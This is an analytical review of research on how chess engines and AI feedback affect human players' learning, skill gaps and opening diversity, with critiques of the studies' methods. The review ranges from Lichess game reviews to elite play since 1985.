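The games come from Lichess, a non-profit site where people play more than 90 million games a month. After a game, a player can request a Stockfish review, which shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been.

Lichess records that someone requested a review of a game, but not who. In a game between two people, it could have been either player or a spectator. Riedl and Bogert therefore used games against bots, which are accounts run by engines of various strengths. People mostly play bots for practice, and nobody else is likely to want a review of such a game. The researchers kept each person's first 50 rated games against bots, 403,010 games in all.

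Stockfish 16 estimated how much each move in the games changed the player's chances of winning, and a Lichess formula turned these estimates into an accuracy score out of 100 for each game. The average score was 88, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Unlike centipawn loss, this score hardly falls when a player who is far ahead chooses a safer move.

The average person contributed fewer than eight games, and those who reached 50 games took an average of 53 days. The study therefore covers weeks of practice for most people, whereas Gaessler and Piezunka followed players for years.

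### People reviewed their wins more than their losses

Players requested reviews of 15 per cent of their games. They reviewed 21 per cent of the games they won or drew and 11 per cent of those they lost. About three in five reviews were of wins or draws, although players lost 57 per cent of their games.

Stronger players were more likely to review their losses. Players rated about 300 points higher had 23 per cent higher odds of reviewing a loss, but nearly the same odds of reviewing other games. For example, if the lower-rated player reviewed 11 per cent of losses, the higher-rated player would review about 13 per cent.

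Riedl and Bogert suspect that temporary changes in motivation explain much of the reluctance to review losses. Someone who is tired or bored may play badly and also skip the review. When they corrected for this, losing a game appeared to make a review slightly more likely. But the corrected estimate was 0.14 with a standard error of 1.27, and a second version of the model gave −0.06. They argue that a few extreme results can inflate the standard error even when most of the repeated estimates fall on the same side of zero. The change of sign between the two versions is still a reason to doubt the result.

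### Reviewing losses went with better play

Before any correction for motivation, each loss a player had reviewed was associated with 0.05 points more accuracy in later games, and each reviewed win with 0.05 points less. Ten reviewed losses would therefore correspond to a gain of half a point, which is small next to the standard deviation of 6.5. Reviews overall had no association with later play. The model compares each player's results at different times, so lasting differences in talent cannot explain these associations. An earlier version of the study presented the associations as effects of the feedback, helpful after failures and harmful after successes.

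The same pattern could appear even if nobody learned anything. Suppose a player whose ability never changes plays ten games, wins the fifth with a score of 91, and scores 88 in each of the others. The player reviews the fifth game. The first five games average 88.6 and the last five average 88.0, so the player seems to have become worse after the review. If the fifth game were instead a loss with a score of 86, the first five would average 87.6 and the player would seem to have improved.

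This distortion shrinks as the number of games grows, and the estimates also shrank. For reviewed losses, the association was 0.11 points over people's first 30 games, 0.06 over the first 50 and 0.03 over the first 70. For reviewed wins, it was −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01 over the same numbers of games. Diminishing returns to real learning could also make the estimates shrink.

A separate check on games against people is more persuasive because the graded games do not include the reviewed ones. Among 2,459 people, each reviewed loss to a bot was associated with 0.15 points higher accuracy against human opponents (p < .05). The estimate fell to 0.09 and was no longer significant without reviewed wins in the model.

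Riedl and Bogert say that reviewing one loss improved accuracy as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in rating, or about 300 points. That can't be right as a measure of learning, because their model uses only short-term changes in each player's own rating, which are a poor guide to differences in skill. Across different players in the main sample, a rating 300 points higher goes with about 1.4 more points of accuracy. On that scale, the 0.15-point gain from reviewing a loss would be worth very roughly 30 rating points, which still seems a lot for one review.

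### Separating the review from the person who wants it

Self-selection could explain these results, because keen players may review more games and also read books, solve puzzles and concentrate harder. Comparing each player with themselves over time does not remove the problem, because a player's enthusiasm can change within a few weeks.

Riedl and Bogert tried to remove it with the control-function method. The method needs an instrument, which is something that changes how likely a person is to request a review but affects later play in no other way. It has three steps:

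1. Predict whether a person will review a game, using the instruments and other known facts about the player and the game.
2. Subtract the prediction from what the person did. If the model gave a 20 per cent chance of a review and the person requested one, the remainder, or residual, is 0.8. If it gave a 70 per cent chance, the residual is 0.3. A high residual may be a sign of unusual enthusiasm.
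3. Add the residual to the equation that explains later play:

accuracy = β × earlier reviews + ρ × residual + other terms

If the instruments are good, the residual absorbs the effect of enthusiasm and β is the effect of the reviews themselves. A ρ far from zero is a sign of self-selection. The researchers used one residual for reviewing and another for losing. For reviewing, ρ was 0.33, which is consistent with keen people both reviewing more and playing better. The estimates of β for reviews overall, for reviewed losses and for reviewed wins all rounded to 0.00.

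Neither instrument for reviewing is convincing. One is whether the player had used the feature before, on the reasoning that people cannot use something they do not know about. But players choose when to try it, and may first do so in the same week that they start to study seriously. The variable also seems to be miscoded. According to the appendix, prior use multiplied the odds of a review by about seven quadrillion. A number that large arises when one of the two groups contains no reviews, which suggests that the variable counted a player's first review as prior use, and so partly recorded the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

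The other instrument is the number of games other people reviewed that day. It was meant to capture server failures and maintenance, which affect everybody, but it predicted a person's own reviews only weakly. It also rises when more people are online, and those people may play differently from the usual crowd. Changes in Lichess's own limits would be a cleaner source of variation. Lichess's *Changelog (2020)* reports that the site reduced the number of reviews a person could request in November 2020 and restored the limit to 30 a day in December, though only very heavy users would have noticed.

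The residual for losing appears to measure whether the player lost the game being graded, rather than motivation. Its coefficient was −5.17, and the published correlations imply that people's accuracy was about five points lower in games they lost than in other games. Controlling for losses would remove much of the arithmetical distortion described above, but it would also hide some real learning, since people who play better lose less often.

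The corrected result comes from only 8,304 of the 52,251 people, apparently those who reviewed some of their games but not all, so it cannot show what would happen if people who never review began to. A request for a review may lead to half an hour of study or a glance at the score, and Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that they could not observe how deeply people engaged. They also could not see all engine use. Lichess's *Stockfish 14 has arrived* distinguishes between analysis on the site's servers and analysis in the player's browser. Someone who used the browser version, or a program at home, might appear in the data as not having reviewed the game. The study gives good reason to distrust simple comparisons of users with non-users, but it does not establish that reviews are useless.

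### Whether reviews widen the skill gap

Riedl and Bogert split players at the median rating. Each review was associated with accuracy 0.037 points higher in the stronger half and 0.021 points higher in the weaker half, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. They conclude that access to AI widens the skill gap.

The researchers also say that these figures are not corrected for self-selection. They think this does not matter for the gap, because the association describes how skill is changing among real users, whatever the cause. But if motivated people would have improved just as much without reviews, as the researchers argue elsewhere in the study, the gap would have widened without reviews too. Their evidence can support the claim that stronger players who use reviews improve faster, but not that access to reviews is the reason.

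The difference is also small. Someone who reviewed 15 per cent of 50 games would have seven or eight reviews, over which the stronger half would gain only about 0.12 points on the weaker half. The researchers did not report whether the spread of ability on the site grew over time. Ratings of recent accounts are unreliable too. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) explains that every Lichess account starts at 1,500. In the average game in Riedl and Bogert's data, the player had been active for about eight weeks, so some people in the weaker half may have been strong players who were new to the site.

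Stronger players may still learn more from a review. An engine may reject a natural move because of a sequence that a club player could not have calculated. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines often recommend sequences that most people, particularly non-experts, cannot follow. Engine scores can also predict people's results poorly. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a reproducible skew in outcomes from positions that engines assess as equal. A strong player is better able to notice when the engine's advice is correct but impractical.

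However, skilled players don't always use help sensibly. In a field experiment described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, strong players also asked for too much help, and those who enjoyed chess for its own sake did only somewhat better.

### Fewer kinds of opening

Thousands of people who take advice from the same engine may start to play the same way. Riedl and Bogert looked for this in openings, which a standard reference work sorts into several hundred types. They grouped players by how many reviews they had requested, and the groups with more reviews played a narrower range of openings (a correlation of −0.59). This does not show that reviews narrowed anyone's play, because keen players may prefer a small, well-prepared repertoire.

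To look for evidence of cause and effect, the researchers studied 42 updates that Lichess made between November 2020 and June 2023. They classed 24 as related to engine analysis and 18 as unrelated. For each day, they drew random samples of 100 games from the whole site and calculated how varied the openings were. They compared the days before and after each update, and did the same for 100 random dates when nothing in particular had happened.

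| Event | Change in variety, 15 days either side | Change in variety, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| 24 updates related to analysis | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| 18 other updates | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| 100 random dates | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The changes are measured in standard deviations of daily variety. The fall after analysis updates was barely significant in the shorter period (p = .043) and clearer in the longer one, while the changes around random dates were indistinguishable from zero. Compared with the other updates, analysis updates reduced variety by 0.33 standard deviations over 15 days.

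The findings depend heavily on how the researchers classified the updates. They counted an update as related to AI if its release notes contained the word "analysis". Lichess's notes for 16 December 2020 announce a stronger engine for analysis and a higher limit on reviews, but also changes to a trial version of its new puzzles. The full puzzle system followed on 22 December, in an entry that does not mention analysis. The rule would also count a cut in the number of reviews the same way as an increase. The notes of 9 November 2020, just before the study period, announced such a cut.

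Those two December updates were six days apart, so the days between them fell both after the first and before the second. Such overlaps must have been common, since 42 updates in about 30 months is one every three weeks. The 15-day periods before and after updates would often overlap, and the 30-day periods nearly always would. Christmas also fell shortly after both December updates, and people who play over the holidays may choose different openings.

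The dates of the engine upgrades are also uncertain. Lichess admitted at the end of 2022 that it had been "slacking on keeping the changelog in sync". When Stockfish 14 arrived, volunteers who lend their computers to the site had to install it themselves, and the browser version came later, so people did not all get the new engine on the same day. Other new features could have directly changed which openings people played. During 2022, Lichess sorted its puzzles by opening and extended its opening explorer, which shows what others have played in a position, from a sample to all rated games on the site.

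The rise in variety of 0.19 standard deviations after unrelated updates is also hard to explain. Riedl and Bogert credit puzzles and other training features, but many release notes list mostly bug fixes and small site changes. Something else may be affecting the figures, so a fall of 0.14 is not strong evidence that engine reviews make people play alike.

Data on individuals show a slight effect in the same direction as the main result. Doubling the number of past reviews raised the odds that a person would repeat a recent opening by about 3 per cent, and a little more for stronger players. The researchers say they cannot fully rule out that people also converge because they are dropping bad openings.

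A narrower repertoire could slow learning. Schut, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, followed 1,873 Lichess players over hundreds or thousands of games each. Players who faced a wider range of opening positions improved more, as did those who thought longer before moving. Self-selection is a problem here too, because curious players may both seek variety and study harder.

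### Why chess computers seemed to narrow the gap

Gaessler and Piezunka found that weaker players gained most from access to chess computers, whereas Riedl and Bogert found that stronger players improved more per review. The studies differ in so many ways that both findings could be correct.

| | Chess computers, 1970–2000 | Lichess reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | Tournament players | Online players who practised against bots |
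| What researchers observed | Whether machines were on sale in the region | Whether someone requested a review |
| Main use of the machine | Opponent | Judge of finished games |
| Other ways to practise | Books, clubs and tournaments | Puzzles, lessons and online opponents at any hour |
| Period | Years | Mostly weeks |
| Evidence on the gap | Weaker players gained more, and the spread of ratings grew less in the West | More improvement per review among stronger players, with no correction for self-selection |

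Everyone in the Lichess study was already playing against a machine, the kind of training that seemed to help in the 1980s. Riedl and Bogert tested whether a review added any benefit beyond that training. Even if a review adds nothing, practice games against a bot could still help, and could help weaker players most. The older study separates the effects of practice and review less clearly, because its estimate may include some benefit from software that annotated games.

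Chess computers also helped weaker tournament players catch up in the 1980s, because only they could buy a machine stronger than themselves. Gaessler and Piezunka thought better machines could eventually train even the best players. Strong players can now learn from Stockfish too, so this levelling effect has disappeared.

Access to engine feedback can help weaker players more than stronger players for the same amount of use, and still widen the gap between them if the weaker players use it less. Suppose reviewing a loss adds two rating points for a weak player and one for a strong player. If the weak player reviews one loss a month and the strong player reviews five, the strong player gains three more points a month. The difference in use on Lichess was much smaller than in this example, so it could explain only part of the contrast between the studies.

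The scarcity of opponents may also have mattered. In 1980, a keen player in a small town could not find suitable opponents through enthusiasm alone. A keen Lichess user who skipped reviews could still solve puzzles or find a human opponent within minutes. Reviews would then add little for motivated people, as Riedl and Bogert believe, and unmotivated people would not use them. Tournament players have already shown some commitment by entering events, so differences in motivation may have mattered less among them than among people who try a website for a few weeks.

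An experiment could separate these explanations. Lichess could hide the review button, including the browser version, from a random group of new users, and offer practice against bots to a random half of those with the button and a random half of those without it. A year later, researchers would compare the groups' games against human opponents. Random assignment would make average motivation the same in each group. Records of how long people spent on each review would help show whether weaker players gained less because they used reviews less or because they understood them less.

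If ratings typically changed by about 100 points over the year, such a trial would need roughly 1,300 people with reviews and 1,300 without to detect an average gain of 11 points, as large as the one from chess computers. To detect an 11-point difference in the gain between the stronger and weaker halves, it would need about 5,200 people with reviews and 5,200 without. These numbers would be far larger if most people ignored the button, as they did after 85 per cent of the games in Riedl and Bogert's data.

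## Experiments that gave chess players AI help or AI lessons

Experiments avoid self-selection because researchers, not players, decide who gets which kind of help. In a 12-week trial, chess club members who could ask for the best move at any time learned less than half as much as members who could not. In a much smaller study with no control group, four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after seeing examples. There is less evidence about help during a game, and much of it comes from programs used in place of people.

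### A button that revealed the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran the trial and reported it in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), all 216 participants had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They practised at home for $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

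The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both used the same app and played against an engine set to their own level. The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, explains how the help worked. In important positions, the app alerted both groups that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the move the player had missed, with an explanation. One group could also press a button to see the best move before playing.

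After 12 weeks, the group without the button had improved by 64 per cent and the group with it by 30 per cent. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a difference remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks later. These percentages are not on the Elo scale, so they can't be compared with the 11 points that Gaessler and Piezunka estimated for chess computers.

Players came to rely on the button more, pressing it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by one of the researchers. The button helped them play better during training, but the other group eventually caught up without it. Many players said using the button made them feel they had accomplished less. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, more of the button group chose no tips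 (40 per cent) than any other option.

The button group also played 24 per cent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, the missing games alone would have reduced a gain of 64 per cent to about 49 per cent. Less practice could explain nearly half the difference between the groups, and the rest would have to come from learning less per game.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the button slowed learning, but the evidence about why is weaker. According to INSEAD Knowledge, asking for help did harm when the problem was difficult but within the player's reach, and made little difference when it was very easy or very hard. But the players chose when to press the button, so those who often asked about manageable problems may have differed in other ways. Switching the button on and off at random during games would test this explanation better.

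The trial also had no randomly chosen group that trained without AI. Both groups improved more than club members who had not joined the study, but people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training are probably keener than those who don't. The trial also didn't test a limited number of reveals, such as three per game, so the result does not show that every use of such a button is harmful. The result does fit Yao's suggestion that chess computers helped players learn because they still had to choose every move themselves.

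### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that are missing from human games, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They represented each idea, or "concept", as a list of numbers, v, that assigns weights to the activity of units inside AlphaZero's neural network. To find a concept, they compared a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with similar sequences that it rejected. They then searched for a v, with as few large weights as possible, that satisfied

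v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activity at step t of the preferred and rejected sequences. The concept therefore scores at least as high throughout the preferred sequence. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless for teaching. The researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, and discarded the 97.6 per cent that failed. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games accounted for them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

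The four grandmasters were among the top 0.004 per cent of the world's ranked players. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), lists one with a rating between 2,600 and 2,700 Elo points and the other three between 2,700 and 2,800. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never labelled the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

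| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The last player's second score appears to have been 7 of 16, not the 7 of 15 printed in the journal article. A score of 7 of 16 matches both the improvement of 6 percentage points in the same table and the 44 per cent in the preprint.

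The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 46 per cent. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average gain seven standard errors above zero. But scores can change only by whole puzzles, and changes with this average and mix of rises, ties and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is much less conclusive.

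The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the tests before and after the lesson, so the second set should not have been systematically easier. However, the players may have learned only that the answers in this study tended to be strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual moves all the time. They did have a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned less from randomly chosen positions than from examples of a concept. They could have run the same check on people by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions.

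Matching AlphaZero's moves in puzzles also does not mean that a player will win more games. In the second round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The preprint suggests that they did so because they were more comfortable with familiar strategies.

### Why the best move can be poor advice

One puzzle from the study shows how a move's strength can depend on what follows. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, inviting Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. White loses no time because Black has also used a move, and the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king.

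In one continuation that Schut and colleagues give, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a bishop's line to the queen. Instead of moving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up the queen, usually worth nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, usually worth six together. White is better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, but lost if that pawn has not moved.

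A club player who would never consider sacrificing the queen gains nothing from making the sacrifice possible. The detour has other advantages, as the grandmaster noticed after seeing the analysis, including a target for White's pawns. But an engine's evaluation of a move assumes the player will follow it up as well as the engine would. Someone who copies the first move and then plays alone may reach a position they do not know how to handle.

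*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* proposes a way to measure this difficulty. It considers the two best moves in a position and gives a player's chance of choosing the better one as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the difference between the moves in centipawns. Δ₀ describes how large a difference has to be before the player can reliably notice it, and the study sets it at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners.

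Suppose an engine rates move A at +0.80 and move B at +0.40. After A, the player must make four difficult choices, and each mistake costs half a pawn. After B, any sensible move keeps the advantage. The formula gives the following average results:

| Player | Chance of making each choice correctly | Average value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99% | +0.79 | +0.40 |
| Intermediate | 73% | +0.26 | +0.40 |
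| Beginner | 62% | +0.04 | +0.40 |

The engine would recommend A to everyone, but only the expert should follow the advice.

The study applied its formula to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people. That conclusion is too strong. The skill levels are rough assumptions, since the study did not test beginners or intermediate players. Its measure also counts a sequence as difficult when several moves are almost equally good, even though choosing the wrong one barely worsens the position. If the best move is only five centipawns better than the next, the model's beginner misses it almost half the time but loses just 2.4 centipawns on average.

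Results from real games suggest that engine evaluations are a reasonable guide in common openings. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality. After adjusting for the players' ratings, White's score in a typical position differed from expectation by about two points per 100 games, equivalent to 12 or 13 rating points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same positions tended to favour the same side in a separate group of accounts. Players on the less successful side also spent longer thinking. The differences may come from the players rather than the positions, since people who choose an opening may know it unusually well. Whatever the cause, an error of two points per 100 games is small for advice to a club player.

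### Engines that allow for a weaker partner

An engine can give more suitable advice if it can predict what the person will do next. Maia, which stood in for the human player in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations, makes such predictions. Its developers trained it on tens of millions of human games to choose the move a person would probably play, good or bad. It has separate versions for different skill levels, none of which searches ahead. Maia 1100 imitates Lichess players who are stronger than only about 20 per cent of the site's users.

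In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues used Maia 1100 as the weak partner in two team games. In the first, a coin toss before every move decided which partner played it. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece and the weak partner chose a move with it. One team paired Maia with a small version of Leela Chess Zero, and the other paired Maia with an engine designed to work with a weaker player.

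The best engine in the coin-toss game considered who might make the next two moves and chose the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66 points per 100 games against Leela's team, although it scored 14 per 100 against Leela in ordinary chess. In hand and brain, the best partner was Maia itself with the ability to search ahead. Its team scored 60 points per 100 games against Leela's team, but it scored half a point per 100 when it played Leela alone. That puts it about 70 Elo points ahead of Leela as a partner and about 920 behind as a player.

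The new engine did better in the coin-toss games partly because its moves, though slightly worse than Leela's, left its Maia partner with easier decisions. On average, each move by the new engine reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela. Its partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The new engine also led the opposing Maia into mistakes, so its 66 per cent score partly reflects skill at exploiting weak opponents.

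People use similar tactics. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he often makes choices that are not the best but suit his weaker partner. Helping a real person would be harder for an engine than helping Maia, because the engine in the coin-toss game had an exact model of how Maia chose its moves. The partners also could not consult each other, unlike a player and an engine in centaur chess.

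These experiments show that the strongest engine is not always the best partner for a weaker player. But they do not show that the weaker player adds anything, because both teams had to let Maia make some of the decisions, and Hamade and colleagues were not trying to beat Leela playing alone.

### Advice during a game

*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) tested instruction on 68 non-experts, who were recruited online and randomly assigned to four conditions. On each of three days, they played three test games, three games with instruction and three more test games, always as White against Stockfish. The games started from positions taken from a learning website and lasted six moves on average, so they tested a much narrower skill than full games do.

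Players improved from day to day, so the study needed separate groups to distinguish the effect of instruction from that of practice. The final sample had only 60 people, about 15 per condition, so the study could reliably detect only large differences. The researchers also excluded anyone who won every game because they assumed these players were already experts. Good instruction could also produce a perfect record, so this rule might have hidden some of the benefit of instruction.

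Experience may affect whether people accept advice. In the strategy game Diplomacy, novices followed about a third of an AI's suggested moves, while experienced players tended to disregard them, according to *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024). These results do not show which group judged the advice better, because some of the rejected suggestions may have been bad.

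Simulations can show how much a team might gain by always trusting the right member. When Shoresh and Loewenstein let an idealised manager choose between Maia and an almost equally strong version of Leela, the team scored 80 points per 100 games. The best practical manager's team scored only 54. Part of the idealised manager's advantage, however, came from exact information about how the opponent would reply, which no real player has.

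Research on whether people and engines achieve more together is scarce. In Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey, 63 of the 84 groups of studies examined how people or programs choose moves, and only seven evaluated synergy. The true number may be lower, because that category can include studies that compare people with and without AI but never test the AI alone. Only five of the seven were also classified as studies of people, and none covered language models. The survey covers research from 2023 onward, so it leaves out work from the freestyle era, such as Regan's.

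Ciancarini and Pareschi also point out that as engines improve, people have fewer chances to correct them but can still overrule good moves. Suppose an engine makes a mistake on one move in 100, and a player catches half of these mistakes. If all errors are equally harmful, the player cancels the benefit by wrongly overruling one good move in 198. If the engine makes a mistake on only one move in 1,000, overruling one good move in about 2,000 is enough to cancel the benefit.

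## Elite play and the chess profession since engines

Games between elite players show what people can do unaided after years of training with engines. Top players' moves have come somewhat closer to engines' choices since the mid-1990s, but engines are only one of several possible causes. Professional chess has kept its audience and sponsors, even though people now rely on engines rather than grandmasters to judge good play.

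### Elite move quality since 1985

In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić and colleagues graded 11.6 million moves from slow tournament games played between 1985 and 2021. For each year, they selected the world's 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. About half of the moves came from these players and half from their opponents. The researchers dropped the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60, and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate the rest. The two main measures were the Lichess accuracy score and the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice.

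The top 20 played at about the same level until the mid-1990s, improved slightly until the early 2010s and then levelled off. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of their moves that matched the engine's rose by about two percentage points. Strittmatter and colleagues found a rise of more than eight points over the same period, but they studied only world champions and their opponents.

Bilalić and colleagues also looked for years in which performance suddenly jumped. The juniors improved abruptly in about 1999 on both measures. The top 20 had no jump in accuracy, and their only jump in matching moves came in about 1986, when engines were still far too weak to teach them. The article's introduction describes marked improvements among the best players in the late 1990s and again in the late 2010s, but its results do not support this.

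The top players' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best engine available each year. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that mostly grew over the same 37 years will be correlated, and the number of internet users would probably fit about as well.

Neural-network engines had made no visible difference to the top 20 players by 2021. Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and went unbeaten in 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020, but his moves had been slightly more accurate in 2012 and 2013. The data end about 15 months after Stockfish 12 appeared, so they would not show later effects. The researchers argue that the new engines were less than 30 points stronger than the old ones, but Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate that Stockfish 12 alone brought an improvement of about 130 points.

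The results for ordinary tournament players suggest another reason why the elite gained little. Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated that the improvement shrinks from 206 points for players rated 1,700 to 82 for those rated 2,300. If this linear trend continued, the improvement would reach zero at a rating of about 2,690, just below the ratings of the world's best players. This extrapolation is speculative because they fitted the line only to games in which the players' average rating was between 1,700 and 2,300.

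Both the top 20 and the juniors played less accurately in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits or playing from home during the pandemic may explain this, and *Game Intelligence* (2023) cites a separate study in which players did worse remotely than in person. In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) thinks that top players chose weaker moves to confuse their opponents, but he did not test this. The juniors' decline was so steep that the over-65s ended the period with significantly better scores. The best over-65s had surely not become stronger than the best juniors, so the scores probably also reflect how difficult the positions were.

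World championship matches provide a longer series. Anbarci and Ismail (2024), in *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, used Stockfish 16 to add up both players' errors in nine tied matches. Because the matches lasted from 10 to 24 games, the table shows errors per game, averaged across the two players.

| Tied match | Errors per player per game, in pawns |
|---|---|
| 1910, Lasker–Schlechter | 10.1 |
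| 1951, Botvinnik–Bronstein | 8.1 |
| 1954, Botvinnik–Smyslov | 4.9 |
| 1987, Kasparov–Karpov | 3.8 |
| 2004, Kramnik–Leko | 5.0 |
| 2006, Kramnik–Topalov | 11.3 |
| 2012, Anand–Gelfand | 3.6 |
| 2016, Carlsen–Karjakin | 3.4 |
| 2018, Carlsen–Caruana | 2.3 |

The three most recent matches have the lowest figures, but the improvement was not steady. The 2006 match looks worse than the 1910 match, largely because one player's errors added up to more than five times the other's, and a few very large mistakes can dominate such a total. The matches compared here are also an unusual sample because they all ended in a tie, as only nine of the 50 matches in the researchers' data did.

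### Memory, numbers and other explanations

Players can match an engine more often just by memorising more of its moves. Suppose a game has 30 graded moves, and a player matches the engine on half of the moves he has to work out himself. Each additional move he memorises raises his expected number of matches by 0.5. Memorising 1.2 more moves per game would therefore raise his share of matches by two percentage points, as much as the top 20 gained between 1995 and 2010.

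Dropping the first ten moves does not rule this out, because preparation often goes deeper. Anicker mentions a French grandmaster whose opponent surprised him with a computer-prepared sacrifice on move 18. Anbarci and Ismail counted errors from the first move, so long memorised openings would lower their error counts even more.

The top 20 also gets stronger when more people play, even if nobody learns anything new. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) used a database of 3.4 million games between players rated at least 2,000 and found that the number of active players per year had grown in recent decades. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 points, the best 20 of 20,000 players will average about 60 points more than the best 20 of 10,000. The effect is smaller if the newcomers are weaker than the existing players.

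The juniors' jump in about 1999 is harder to explain this way, because populations rarely double in a year or two. Home computers, large game databases and the internet all became widely available at around the same time. A teenager in a country with few masters could then study master games and find strong opponents online. Bilalić and colleagues give the example of Carlsen, who grew up in Norway, where chess had little history. They call their evidence for the effect of engines in that period "largely circumstantial".

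Players also reach a high level earlier. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, a record that lasted until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months, and it is now 12 years and 4 months. In November 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju of India began defending his world title against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Both were 20, which made it the youngest championship match ever, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Match* (2026). Engines give young players knowledge that once took decades to collect, but so do databases and online games, and ambitious parents may be starting their children sooner.

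### Openings that everyone can check

Engines have made good opening moves easy to find and hard to keep secret. When a player uses a new idea in a tournament, everyone following the games online sees it, and any rival can use a free engine that evening to look for the best reply. Ben-Moshe and Genesove add that players used to doubt engines' evaluations of blocked or strategic positions. Neural networks removed most of that doubt, so players now spend less time questioning a recommended move and more time trying to understand it.

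Old opening preparation therefore loses most of its value. In November 2026, the coach Peter Heine Nielsen posted on X some of the opening analysis for a world championship match. ChessBase's *Leaked* (2026) said Gukesh and Sindarov had no reason to worry, because the analysis was 15 years old.

Another weakness of memorised analysis is that a player may remember an engine's first 20 moves without knowing why they are good, and then go wrong when the opponent does something unexpected. Anicker quotes a commentator at the 2024 world championship who said preparation was hard because the computer "is far, far too strong for you". Some grandmasters respond by memorising even more, while others play a slightly inferior move early on so that the opponent has to start thinking.

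Suppose, as an invented example, that White expects to score 0.54 with the engine's favourite opening, which the opponent knows well. A weaker opening scores 0.52 against a prepared opponent but 0.60 against an unprepared one. The weaker opening is the better choice if there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the opponent has not studied it. Once White has played it in public, that chance might fall to 10 per cent. The expected score would then be 0.528, which is below 0.54, and White would need a new surprise.

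Players with the same engine can still differ in how much they remember and how many helpers they can pay to search for ideas. Extra computing power lets a team check more positions before a match, though it matters less now that a free engine on a laptop is so strong. The scarcest skill may be knowing which positions a particular opponent will find difficult. Software makers are trying to automate this too. ChessBase's *AI Powered Opening Preparation* (2026) shows how a top player could use the company's new program to prepare for a named opponent, drawing on millions of games within seconds. Even if the program works as advertised, it may not give the player an advantage, because the opponent can buy it too.

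Many players think that shared engines have made people play alike. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, surveyed 50 people, most of them from university teams at a tournament in Bologna in September 2025. Sixty per cent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style, and all agreed that surprise still mattered in games between people. With only 50 answers, the true share who think styles have become more alike could be between about 46 and 74 per cent. The survey also described players' and scholars' worries about sameness before asking about style, which may have encouraged people to agree.

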